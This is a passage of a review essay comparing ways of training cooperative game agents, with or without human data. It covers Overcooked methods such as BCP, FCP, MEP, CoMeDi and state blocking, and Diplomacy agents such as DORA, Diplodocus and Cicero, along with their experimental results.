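The stag hunt is the most interesting case because the recordings led the agents to a better convention than they found by themselves. Human replays helped AlphaStar for a similar reason, although its task was hard because it required a long sequence of correct decisions, whereas agents in the stag hunt have to change course together.

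OSP uses recordings to shape the policies of all the simulated players, and the finished agent plays one half of an equilibrium that fits the recordings. BCP uses them only to shape the practice partner, so the agent can act quite unlike a person if that delivers more soup. OSP can work with far fewer recordings because it assumes that people respond well to each other, which rules out most of the ways they might behave. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption because people make mistakes.

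In Carroll and colleagues' cooperative game tree, an agent that expects people to play the best equilibrium goes left. If people actually blunder half the time, going left earns 4.5 on average, while a BCP agent with an accurate clone would go right and earn an average of 5.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's test partners were trained agents that had already settled on a convention, as their method assumes. Their experiments show that a few observations can be enough to learn which convention such agents use. Whether a few observations of people would be enough depends on how consistently those people follow a convention and how well they play it.

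### Whether variety explains the result

Carroll and colleagues raise a rival explanation for their own findings. Because a clone is erratic, an agent that trains with it encounters many situations that never arise in self-play. BCP may have done better because of this variety rather than the clone's resemblance to people. If so, any sufficiently erratic partner would work, and human data would be unnecessary.

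They thought it unlikely that unfamiliar situations caused self-play's problems, for two reasons. Population training should expose an agent to more situations than self-play does, yet it had the same problems. A planner works out what to do from any situation, but the planner without human data also failed with the proxy.

The argument from population training is weak if, as Strouse and colleagues suggest, agents trained this way end up playing alike. The planner is better evidence, because it could handle unusual situations and failed because it mispredicted its partner's actions. But in the same experiment, replacing those predictions with an approximate human model led to loops, so the results support the need for accurate predictions more than the use of human data of the quality available.

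Carroll and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning over a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They wanted to train one agent to work in any kitchen, and predicted that this might make self-play more viable, because such an agent may have to learn the general ways of coordinating that people use.

Some of the same researchers looked at variety more closely in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). They designed short tests in which the right action is obvious, such as taking over the delivery when the partner has stopped playing. They trained agents with human models, and started some agents' practice games from situations recorded in games between people. Starting from these situations raised scores on the tests, but average reward with a set of held-out simulated partners stayed the same for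 agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with a hand-built model of a human player. This is some evidence against the rival explanation, since the extra variety made the agents more robust without increasing their reward. But all these agents had already practised with a human model, so the experiment doesn't show what the extra situations would have done for plain self-play.

Knott and colleagues also found that practising with a group of clones produced better agents than practising with a group of hand-built models, even though the hand-built models were more varied. They suspect that too much variety made the game too hard to learn. None of their trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests, so even those that had practised with clones were still brittle. A hand-built planner with its abilities set to the maximum passed between 75% and 95%, depending on the category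 of test.

For self-play, the experiment with wider starting situations by Gessler and colleagues favours the rival explanation, at least in the original kitchens. But they also built six new kitchens in which the recipe changes, one cook may be unable to see it, and a wrong delivery can lose points. In these kitchens, self-play agents invented private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Even agents trained from wider starting situations averaged below zero with separately trained partners in four of the six kitchens, although they scored at least 137 with their own copies in every one. Practice in more situations prepares an agent for plates in unusual places, but the agent can't learn from it what someone else means by leaving an onion on the counter.

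Six years after Carroll and colleagues proposed the many-kitchens experiment, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran it in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents across them by self-play alone, excluding the five standard ones. Eighty people played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents had never seen either kitchen, but scored higher with people than FCP agents trained there (p < .001). They also collided with people less often than the other agents did, and participants rated them the least frustrating to work with. On this evidence, Carroll and colleagues' prediction was right.

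E3T scored highest in that study. It is a form of self-play that makes the practice partner partly random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. This comes close to the control that the 2019 study lacked, an erratic partner built without human data, although the prediction network makes it hard to attribute the score to randomness alone. Jha and colleagues didn't include a BCP agent, so the study doesn't show whether training with a partner modelled on people would have worked better still. Liang and colleagues kept BCP as a baseline in their later comparisons.

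But varied surroundings don't always produce shared conventions. Zhang and colleagues used self-play to train agents on a task in which two players earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. Moving the goals around in training prepared the agents for new positions, but their scores dropped when they met an unfamiliar partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners, which Strouse and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to human data. Zhang and colleagues also found conflicting conventions among agents trained across many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

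## The case for training without human data

Strouse and colleagues agree with Carroll and colleagues that plain self-play produces agents that cooperate poorly with people, but they propose a different remedy. They think these agents fail because they have practised with only one kind of partner, and that a designer can supply other kinds without recording anyone. This would avoid the cost and privacy concerns of collecting human data.

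Their argument relies on the agent adapting during the game by watching what its partner does and following along. FCP rewards an agent for learning this, because the partners in the pool are frozen and never adjust to it. Strouse and colleagues also gave their agents a network with a memory of earlier steps. Such an agent doesn't need to know in advance which convention a person will follow, as long as the person behaves enough like some partner in the pool.

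### Variety in conventions and in skill

The 32 self-play cooks in FCP's pool start from different random network weights, so they can settle on different conventions. Differences in skill come from *checkpoints*, frozen copies of each cook saved during its training. The half-trained copy is the one whose score was closest to half the finished cook's. Self-play passes through all three levels of skill anyway, so the checkpoints require no extra training. The final agent trains with all 96 frozen cooks, paired with one at random in each game.

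The researchers trained agents with different pools to find out which kind of variety mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across the five kitchens.

| Practice partners | With the human proxy | With 60 unfamiliar self-play agents | With an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cooks at three levels of skill (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 cooks, fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
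| 32 cooks, fully trained only, with four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 32 cooks at three levels of skill, with four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Leaving the weaker checkpoints out of the pool cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Varying the network design recovered some of the loss, but it did not help when those checkpoints were included.

The number of cooks mattered less. With all three levels of skill, a pool of 4 cooks led to 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, 16 cooks to 10.2 and 32 cooks to 10.6. The gains then levelled off, and 128 cooks led to 10.8. An agent that had practised with 4 cooks at three levels of skill did much better than one that had practised with 32 experts. This fits Gessler and colleagues' later finding that most failures in these kitchens come from unfamiliar situations. A clumsy partner probably gets in the way and leaves onions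 in odd places, as people do. An agent that only meets experts rarely has to cope with that.

But an FCP agent also spends a third of its training with untrained partners, which teaches it to make soup almost alone. It delivered 8.6 soups with an untrained partner and only two more with the human proxy. Part of its advantage may therefore be individual skill. Carroll and colleagues raised the same objection to the Capture the Flag results.

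### The test with people

Each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents from every training method. They earned ten cents for each soup. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. This design is stronger than that of the 2019 study, which gave each person only one type of agent. Because everyone played with all the agents, no method could score higher just by being paired with better players. The analysis also accounted for each person having played many games.

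Teams with an FCP agent delivered the most soups, ahead of teams with a BCP agent (t(1707) = 7.8) and teams with a plain self-play agent (t(1707) = 12.3). Here t is the difference in average deliveries divided by its standard error. BCP also beat self-play (t(1707) = 4.5), so Strouse and colleagues reproduced a central result of the 2019 study with more people.

Participants clearly preferred FCP to self-play (p < .001) but only narrowly preferred it to BCP (p = .047). In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, they sometimes preferred another agent to FCP.

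The recorded games suggest that individual skill explains only part of FCP's lead. In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent divided its work between them about as evenly as people did, while all the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents also favoured one pot, and FCP avoided this without training on any recordings of human play. The FCP agent also spent 35% of its steps moving, more than any other agent, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to go around, while others stayed "stuck" until the person moved.

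BCP agents and agents trained in a population of 32 delivered about the same number of soups with people, but participants preferred the BCP agents (p = .003). Training with a model that imitates people seems to have made the agent more pleasant to work with in a way that the score didn't measure.

### Why FCP's win over BCP is hard to interpret

FCP's win doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because FCP didn't exist then. But the two groups of researchers also built and tested their agents differently.

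| | Carroll and colleagues | Strouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human games per kitchen | 12 to 17 | 5 |
| Agents | One for each kitchen | One for all five kitchens |
| What the agent sees | The whole kitchen | A 7 × 7 window centred on itself |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Agents in the population baseline | 3 | 32 |
| Speed of games with people | 6.7 steps per second | 5 steps per second |

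Strouse and colleagues report that they had 12,000 steps of human data per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in 2019. The gap may be larger, because they presumably counted the two players separately (five games of 1,200 steps come to 6,000 steps), whereas the 2019 figure appears to count each step of a game once. If so, they had about a third as much data. They still found that their clones performed about as well as the earlier ones.

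The larger population may explain why population training beat self-play in the later study but not in the earlier one. Strouse and colleagues suspect that the 2019 population lost its variety because it had only three agents. They also think that centring the view on the agent can help it generalise, which would have benefited all their methods.

A more basic problem is that BCP trained with one human model, while FCP trained with 96 frozen agents. The comparison changes both the source and the number of partners, so it can't show whether self-play partners are better than an equally varied set of human models. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and note that Knott and colleagues had already made BCP more robust by using several human models. A later study also found that BCP outperformed FCP.

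Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the partners by hand, which takes time and could introduce their own biases, and that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. They also tested only one game, with a known and fixed reward.

The reward is the most serious limit. Strouse and colleagues say that their method, like any other without human data, may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. Suppose that everyone in a household washes a pan before using it again, but the reward counts only finished meals. Self-play agents will learn to skip the washing, and a larger pool will contain more agents that skip it. An untrained agent might wash a pan by accident, but the final agent could not learn from this that people always wash theirs, which a recording of one evening's cooking would show.

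### Making partners differ on purpose

FCP leaves it to chance whether its cooks learn different conventions. Later methods reward the partners for being different. *Maximum entropy population training* (MEP), which Zhao, Song and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

reward + α × H(π̄),

where π̄ is the average policy of the whole population in the current situation, α sets the size of the bonus, and H is *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If every cook in the population turns left at a certain corner, the entropy there is zero. If half turn left and half turn right, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Cooks therefore earn more for doing what the rest of the population rarely does.

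The bonus has a flaw, which becomes clear when H(π̄) is split into two parts:

H(π̄) = (average entropy of the individual cooks) + (difference between the cooks).

The second part is called the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. A population in which every cook tosses a coin at the corner also gets the full 0.69, even though all the cooks behave alike. Only the fact that they make less soup discourages them from tossing coins.

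Zhang and colleagues measured the divergence in pools of eight partners. It averaged 0.309 for FCP and 0.336 for MEP over the five kitchens, so the bonus added little to the variety that different starting weights already produced. In Forced Coordination, two of the MEP partners were almost identical, with a divergence of 0.005.

Another approach is to judge partners by whether they can work together. Cooks who take different steps may still cooperate perfectly, in which case an agent gains little from practising with both. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) built their method LIPO on this idea, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*. In simplified form, a new partner π maximises

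J(π, π) − λ × J(π, q),

where q is another partner in the pool and λ is the weight on incompatibility. The new partner has to score well with its own copy and badly with q. In Coordination Ring, if q goes clockwise, going anticlockwise achieves both.

A cook can also score high with its own copy and low with q by sabotaging q. It could follow the same convention as q but begin each game with a secret signal, such as putting an onion on a particular counter. If its partner returns the signal, it cooperates, and otherwise it blocks the corridor. It scores almost perfectly with its own copy and zero with q, so it does as well on the objective as a cook with a new convention. An agent that practises with such partners learns to deal with saboteurs, which is of little use with people.

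*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) presents CoMeDi, which also rewards low cross-play but tries to prevent sabotage through *mixed play*. A mixed-play game starts with a random mixture of moves from π playing with its own copy and π playing with q. From some point on, π plays only with its copy and earns the normal reward. The state of the kitchen doesn't show which kind of game π is in, so if π sabotages every game that looks like one with q, it also loses reward in mixed play. Zhang and colleagues measured the highest divergence, 0.429, in CoMeDi's pool.

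### Blocking a partner's usual route

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes a way of making competent partners change their habits. The method picks a situation from earlier games, such as a cook standing in a certain corner, and makes it costly. The partner's reward on each step becomes

reward − α / (d + ε),

where d is the distance between the current situation and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still wants to deliver soup, so it finds another way of working. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would make it useless. The method therefore estimates how much each block lowers the partner's score and gradually chooses the most harmful ones less often. The final agent practises with its own copy and with blocked partners in equal measure.

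The researchers first tried this in a game where FCP is likely to do badly. Four players start in the centre of a grid and have to cover four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 4! = 24 ways. If self-play is equally likely to settle on any of these, the probability that a pool of N independent runs doesn't include a given division is (23/24)^N. That is 65% for the ten runs used here, and would still be 26% for 32 runs. Out of a possible 1,000 points, FCP agents scored 987 with their own copies and 236 in cross-play. Agents trained with blocked partners scored 982 with their own copies and 957 in cross-play.

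In the kitchen game, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which agent they were playing with. The agents trained with blocked partners scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per delivery and got the best ratings for coordination. The table compares results with people and with other agents, averaged over the kitchens.

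| Method | Cross-play score | Soups per game with a person |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |
| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
| GAMMA, Liang and colleagues' generated partners | 153 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |

Cross-play scores did not reliably predict performance with people. FCP came second with other agents and near the bottom with people, while E3T did much better with people than expected from its cross-play score. State blocking also uses E3T's random actions and its network for predicting the partner's next move. When the researchers removed the blocked partners, the average cross-play score fell from 279 to 126, the same as E3T's. Blocking therefore more than doubled the score with other agents but raised deliveries with people by only about a tenth.

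The comparison with older methods probably overstates the advantage of state blocking. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each kitchen. FCP had 30 practice partners and 30 million training steps, compared with 96 partners and a billion steps in the original study. In Asymmetric Advantages, plain self-play agents scored 500 with their own copies but MEP agents scored only 40, so something had probably gone wrong in the MEP agents' training.

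### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Jha and colleagues showed that self-play across many kitchens can prepare an agent to work with new people. They use a small game to explain why varying the kitchen helps with new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different goals. If the goals never move, players can learn a fixed rule through self-play, such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails when two players have learned opposite rules. Changing the goals and starting positions in every game prevents players from memorising a route, so they have to respond to what they see.

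Agents trained in this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement they had never seen, where a player that responded perfectly would score 0.955. FCP agents did worse even though they had trained on that arrangement, and they also failed when the goals moved.

The kitchen experiment is a somewhat easier test of new surroundings than it sounds, because the agents had trained in rooms with the same floor plans as the kitchens where they worked with people, though never in those exact kitchens. Jha and colleagues' generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, sometimes rotates them, and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random.

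Zhang and colleagues then trained agents in varied kitchens with varied partners. Their partner pool held six self-play cooks, each frozen at an early, middle and late stage of training. Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine the two kinds of variety, without good results. The difference may be that Zhang and colleagues also trained their agents to predict the game's next state. When they removed this task, the agents' cross-play scores dropped clearly.

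Each of the 73 participants played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. The new agents scored higher than Jha and colleagues' agents, and also higher than FCP, MEP and CoMeDi agents that had trained in those same kitchens. Participants rated the new agents as the most adaptable and the least likely to get in the way.

The agents' choices show some of this adaptation. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the right-hand pot, which is nearer, and relies on the partner to bring the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to go to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

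Carroll and colleagues were right that training in many kitchens helps self-play, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the partners need to vary too. But the most varied pool didn't give the best results. By the divergence measure, Zhang and colleagues' partners were slightly less varied than FCP's and much less varied than CoMeDi's. Their advantage may come from having learned to cook in many kitchens or from the prediction task. The study with people didn't test the two separately.

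### When variety is not enough

Sheng and Paleja (*Beyond Partner Diversity*, 2026) argue that invented partners can't cover everything people might do, especially when a third cook joins and there are more ways to divide the work. They also worry that an agent trained to cope with everyone will settle into a safe routine rather than keep up a good pattern of teamwork. Their method, *influence-based team steering*, still uses varied partners but adds two rewards for working well together.

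The first reward applies while the practice teams are learning. It pays a cook for an action that makes a useful response from a teammate more likely:

P(teammate responds within 4 steps | situation and action) − P(teammate responds within 4 steps | situation).

The method averages this over the teammates and counts negative values as zero. A "response" is the action that the method predicts will change the kitchen's state most. For example, passing an onion might earn the reward because the next cook is then more likely to put it in a pot.

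The second reward applies when the final agent practises with these teams. A network looks at the last 20 steps and estimates the probability p(m) that the current play resembles each of five practice teams. Each team has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how well it cooks. The current play then has the estimated quality

Q = Σ p(m) × S(m),

and the agent earns a bonus if Q is higher ten steps later. For example, if play has a 20% resemblance to a team with quality 1 and an 80% resemblance to a team with quality 0.5, Q is 0.6. The agent gains by moving the team towards the better pattern.

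Thirty people tested the method. Ten played alone with each agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each worked with one agent at a time. The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so the agents couldn't benefit from reacting faster. Participants played in three kitchens, including a new one called Pipeline, where onions have to pass along a chain of cooks to reach the pot.

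With one person, steered agents averaged 251 points in Pipeline, compared with 217 for MEP (p = .039) and 174 for GAMMA (p = .0039). The p-value for GAMMA is the smallest that a two-sided test with ten people can produce after Sheng and Paleja's correction, so probably all ten people scored higher with the steered agent than with GAMMA. With two people, steered agents were significantly better only in Forced Coordination, where they averaged 479 points, compared with 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA (p = .035 for both). There were no significant gains in the other two kitchens at either team size. The correction covers only the two comparisons within each kitchen, so the three p-values near .04 are weak evidence.

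Sheng and Paleja didn't include a BCP agent in their study with people, and neither did Zhang and colleagues or the state-blocking researchers. These newer studies show that some ways of inventing partners work better than others, but they don't test whether the best would beat an agent trained on human recordings. Even with higher scores, participants in Sheng and Paleja's study still trusted their human teammates more than the machines.

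## Combining self-play with human data: the Diplomacy agents

The third position is to combine the two methods, using self-play to find strong moves and recordings of human play to learn conventions, meaning which of several equally strong ways of playing people use. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in small games. Lerer was also one of the Meta researchers who applied the idea to Diplomacy, in which a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a single turn.

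### The game

Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who gets 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players secretly write an order for every unit they control, then reveal them all at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province usually fails unless another unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, but its order has to match the attacker's exactly. If England supports a French attack on Belgium and France attacks Holland instead, the support has no effect.

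Most games between experienced players end in a draw. The Meta researchers scored a draw by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing the result by the sum of all seven players' squares. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3% each.

Diplomacy is a zero-sum game among seven players, but two of them can both gain by attacking a third, so self-play's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, point out that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. Still, the game isn't fully cooperative, since only one player can win and allies often betray each other. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

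### Self-play from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. On each turn of a practice game, one network proposes promising actions for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA searches for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions and plays it, and both networks learn from the result. DORA also tries small random changes to good actions, because otherwise the first network would only propose actions it already rates highly and never find new ones.

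The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and all the other rules. It played against top players, who could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance. Self-play without human data had clearly produced a very strong player, although an agent trained purely to exploit DORA won up to 90.5% of games against it, much as Wang and Gleave's attacker beat KataGo.

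The researchers had one agent play the seven-player game against six copies of another. Two of the opponents, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. DipNet imitates people, and SearchBot also searches one turn ahead.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
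| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did better than average among DipNets, but less than half as well as SearchBot, and it did worse than average among SearchBots. DORA agents from separate runs did even worse with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can reach many different equilibria and that an outsider does badly in most of them. Even a player with good tactics gets no allies if it supports the wrong attacks.

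These results are a little hard to interpret because six copies of one agent share all their conventions, so the seventh player is always isolated, and because none of the opponents was a person.

The researchers also trained an agent that started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose moves during self-play. It scored 36.3% among SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. Among DORAs it scored only 3.2%, so human data made the agent better with human-like players but not with all players.

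### How the anchor works

An agent trained on human games can drift away from human play when it is trained further by self-play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that cooperation broke down when Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet this way. The paper's solution, piKL, takes into account a policy learned from human games every time the agent chooses a move.

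Let τ(a) be the probability that people take action a, as predicted by behavioural cloning, and let Q(a) be the action's expected value. The cloned policy τ is the *anchor policy*. The search looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where D is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far π departs from τ:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to actions people rarely take. The number λ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

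At the best π, the quantity Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one action to another would raise the total. Solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but A is worth 0 and B is worth 1.

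| λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 × e^0.01 ≈ 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With λ = 1, always playing B would earn 1 but incur a penalty of log 10, or about 2.3, for a total of −1.3. Copying people earns 0.1 with no penalty. The mixture in the table does best, with a value of 0.23 and a penalty of 0.07, for a total of 0.16. When λ is very small, the agent takes the better move, and when λ is very large, it plays like the people it imitates.

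If A and B are equally valuable, the exponential factors cancel and π equals τ for any λ. The agent therefore follows human habits when choosing between moves of equal value, but it can depart from them when self-play's value estimates differ greatly.

In a game with other players, Q(a) also depends on what they are likely to do, so piKL updates everyone's predicted policy over many rounds. Suppose two allies score 1 only if they attack the same one of two provinces, and people choose the first province 90% of the time. Ordinary self-play could settle on either. Starting from the human policy with λ = 1, each ally ends up choosing the first province about 96% of the time, because people prefer it and the other ally will probably attack it too. With a weaker anchor, at λ = 0.1, the allies could also settle on the second province, depending on where the search starts.

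Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on recorded no-press games and against six copies of the cloned policy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than a search with no anchor and predicted people's orders better. DORA's top-ranked order matched the human player's 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the self-play agent that started from human games.

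The gain in strength matters because clones tend to play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues also found this in chess and Go, where adding search to a clone made it both stronger and better at predicting people's moves. This is probably because people look ahead, and a model that only imitates them does so poorly.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus through self-play, using anchored search to choose the moves. The value network therefore learns from positions that strong, fairly human-like players reach. The anchor stays fixed throughout training.

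They also replaced the single λ with several possible values, because some players stick to common habits and others look harder for the best move. When the finished agent predicts its opponents' moves, it draws λ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a larger value makes its openings more like people's. In the example of the two allies, an agent that predicts people will attack the first province 90% of the time would attack it almost every time, so it can follow the convention more consistently than people do.

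The comparison agents used human games in other ways. BRBot learned a best response to clones, as BCP does. DNVI used human play only as a starting point. DNVI-NPU started the same way but kept its human-trained network to propose moves during self-play. In training, λ went as low as 0.0001 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 for Diplodocus-High.

The researchers tested all of the agents in games with other agents, and four of them in games with people. In the human tournament, 62 participants played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The participants knew that one player was an AI but not which one.

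| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score among agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point and source of proposed moves | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Practice partners | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor | 29% | 26% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, counting the agents, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd.

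The scores from games among agents have a standard error of only one point, but that test favoured Diplodocus because all eight standard opponents relied on human data and five used the same kind of anchored search. The games with people are a fairer test but much noisier, with 50 games per agent and standard errors of three or four points. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. Its lead over BRBot is less than one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament doesn't clearly separate the two. So the games with people are stronger evidence for using human data at all than for using it as an anchor rather than to build practice partners.

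DORA's failure was also milder than its rank suggests. The six people in its games shared the other 87%, an average of 14.5% each, so DORA did about as well as the average participant. Apart from its conventions, DORA may have been at a disadvantage because people targeted it. Some players in Meta's earlier no-press experiments said they had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it, and an agent with strange habits would probably be easier to spot.

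Three Diplomacy experts reviewed 28 games each without knowing which agent was which. They criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours and for failing to expect retaliation. They also noticed plain tactical blunders, so conventions alone don't explain its low score. BRBot kept offering support to everyone, including support that would have helped others take its own centres. It may have picked up this habit from practising with clones, which make blunders that real people avoid.

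All three experts would have preferred a Diplodocus agent as an ally, but they disagreed about which one. Two called Diplodocus-Low's cooperation good or fairly good, and the third called it poor. One thought Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperating. The agents' scores are therefore better evidence that they competed well in games with people than that people found them easy to work with.

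### Cicero and the use of language

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent built to play this version. The researchers had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages in all.

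Cicero uses these records in three places:

- The anchor for planning is a network that predicts people's moves from the position and from the conversation so far.
- Self-play trains the network that judges positions. It uses a second anchor, learned from human moves alone, because simulating conversations during self-play would have cost too much computing power.
- The messages come from a language model that had already learned from internet text. The researchers then trained it to imitate messages from the recorded games.

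On each turn, Cicero predicts what the other players will do, plans its own move and chooses a desired move for the player it is messaging. These two moves form an *intent*, which the language model turns into a message. Cicero plans again each time it sends or receives a message. Its messages normally reflect the move it plans to make, but a filter removes messages likely to help an opponent too much.

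Messages can change Cicero's moves because the anchor depends on the conversation. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will retreat, and pulls back its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts a roughly 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England demands that France also abandon two important provinces, the planner rejects that part of the deal because it would leave Cicero too exposed. A clone of human play might have learned that people usually follow through on such conversations, but Cicero's value estimates keep it from agreeing to everything.

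Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The other players didn't know they were playing with an AI.

The researchers entered only the complete system, so this result can't show how much the anchor and the language model each contributed. The no-press tournament gives some idea of the anchor's value, since Diplodocus scored twice as much as DORA there without any messages. Diplodocus-High scored 27% to its opponents' roughly 12% each, which is about as well as Cicero did against its own opponents. But the players and rules were different, so the comparison doesn't show that Cicero's messages added nothing. An agent that stayed silent or wrote nonsense while everyone else was talking would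 probably find few allies.

A separate test looked at the messages themselves. Experts rated messages written for 126 game situations by three versions of the language model.

| Information the model received besides the conversation | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| The position | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| The position and the intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

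All three versions had learned from human messages, so the test doesn't measure how much that training helped, but it does show that fluent English wasn't enough. Cicero learned how players talk by imitating them, and the planner gave it something sensible to propose. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero modeled only a message's effect on the current turn, not its effect on a longer relationship.

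### Were human data necessary?

The Diplomacy agents almost certainly needed human data for conversation, since nothing in self-play from scratch would lead them to English. Earlier negotiation agents trained by self-play drifted into language that people couldn't understand, even when the agents completed their tasks.

The evidence that agents need human data is weaker for choosing moves. DORA shows that one kind of self-play can find an equilibrium that works poorly with people. It doesn't show that every kind would, since DORA practised only with itself and couldn't cooperate with a DORA from another training run. Plain self-play has the same weakness in the kitchen game, where FCP reduced it without using recordings of people.

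DORA's trouble in the seven-player game more likely came from the number of ways to form and keep alliances than from the difficulty of exploration, the problem for which AlphaStar needed human replays. DORA learned to beat top players in the two-player version on the full Diplomacy map, so the huge number of possible actions doesn't by itself make human data necessary.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to an incomplete reward. Many different policies earn a high score, and the reward doesn't favour the one that people use. On this view, a designer could also solve the problem by writing a more detailed reward. But someone would first have to work out Diplomacy's unwritten rules, such as how a player signals an alliance or how soon people forgive an attack, and would probably learn them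 by watching people play.

The more serious alternative is to train an agent with a varied pool of self-play partners, for example by applying FCP to Diplomacy with DORA agents as the partners. The final agent would have to recognise from a few moves which convention its neighbours were following. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that methods of this kind had succeeded in simplified settings but hadn't proved competitive with people in large-scale ones. Cicero's developers doubt that any pool could be varied enough to cover something like language. Their doubt is reasonable for language, but for moves it is still a prediction, and the contest between DORA and Diplodocus doesn't test it.

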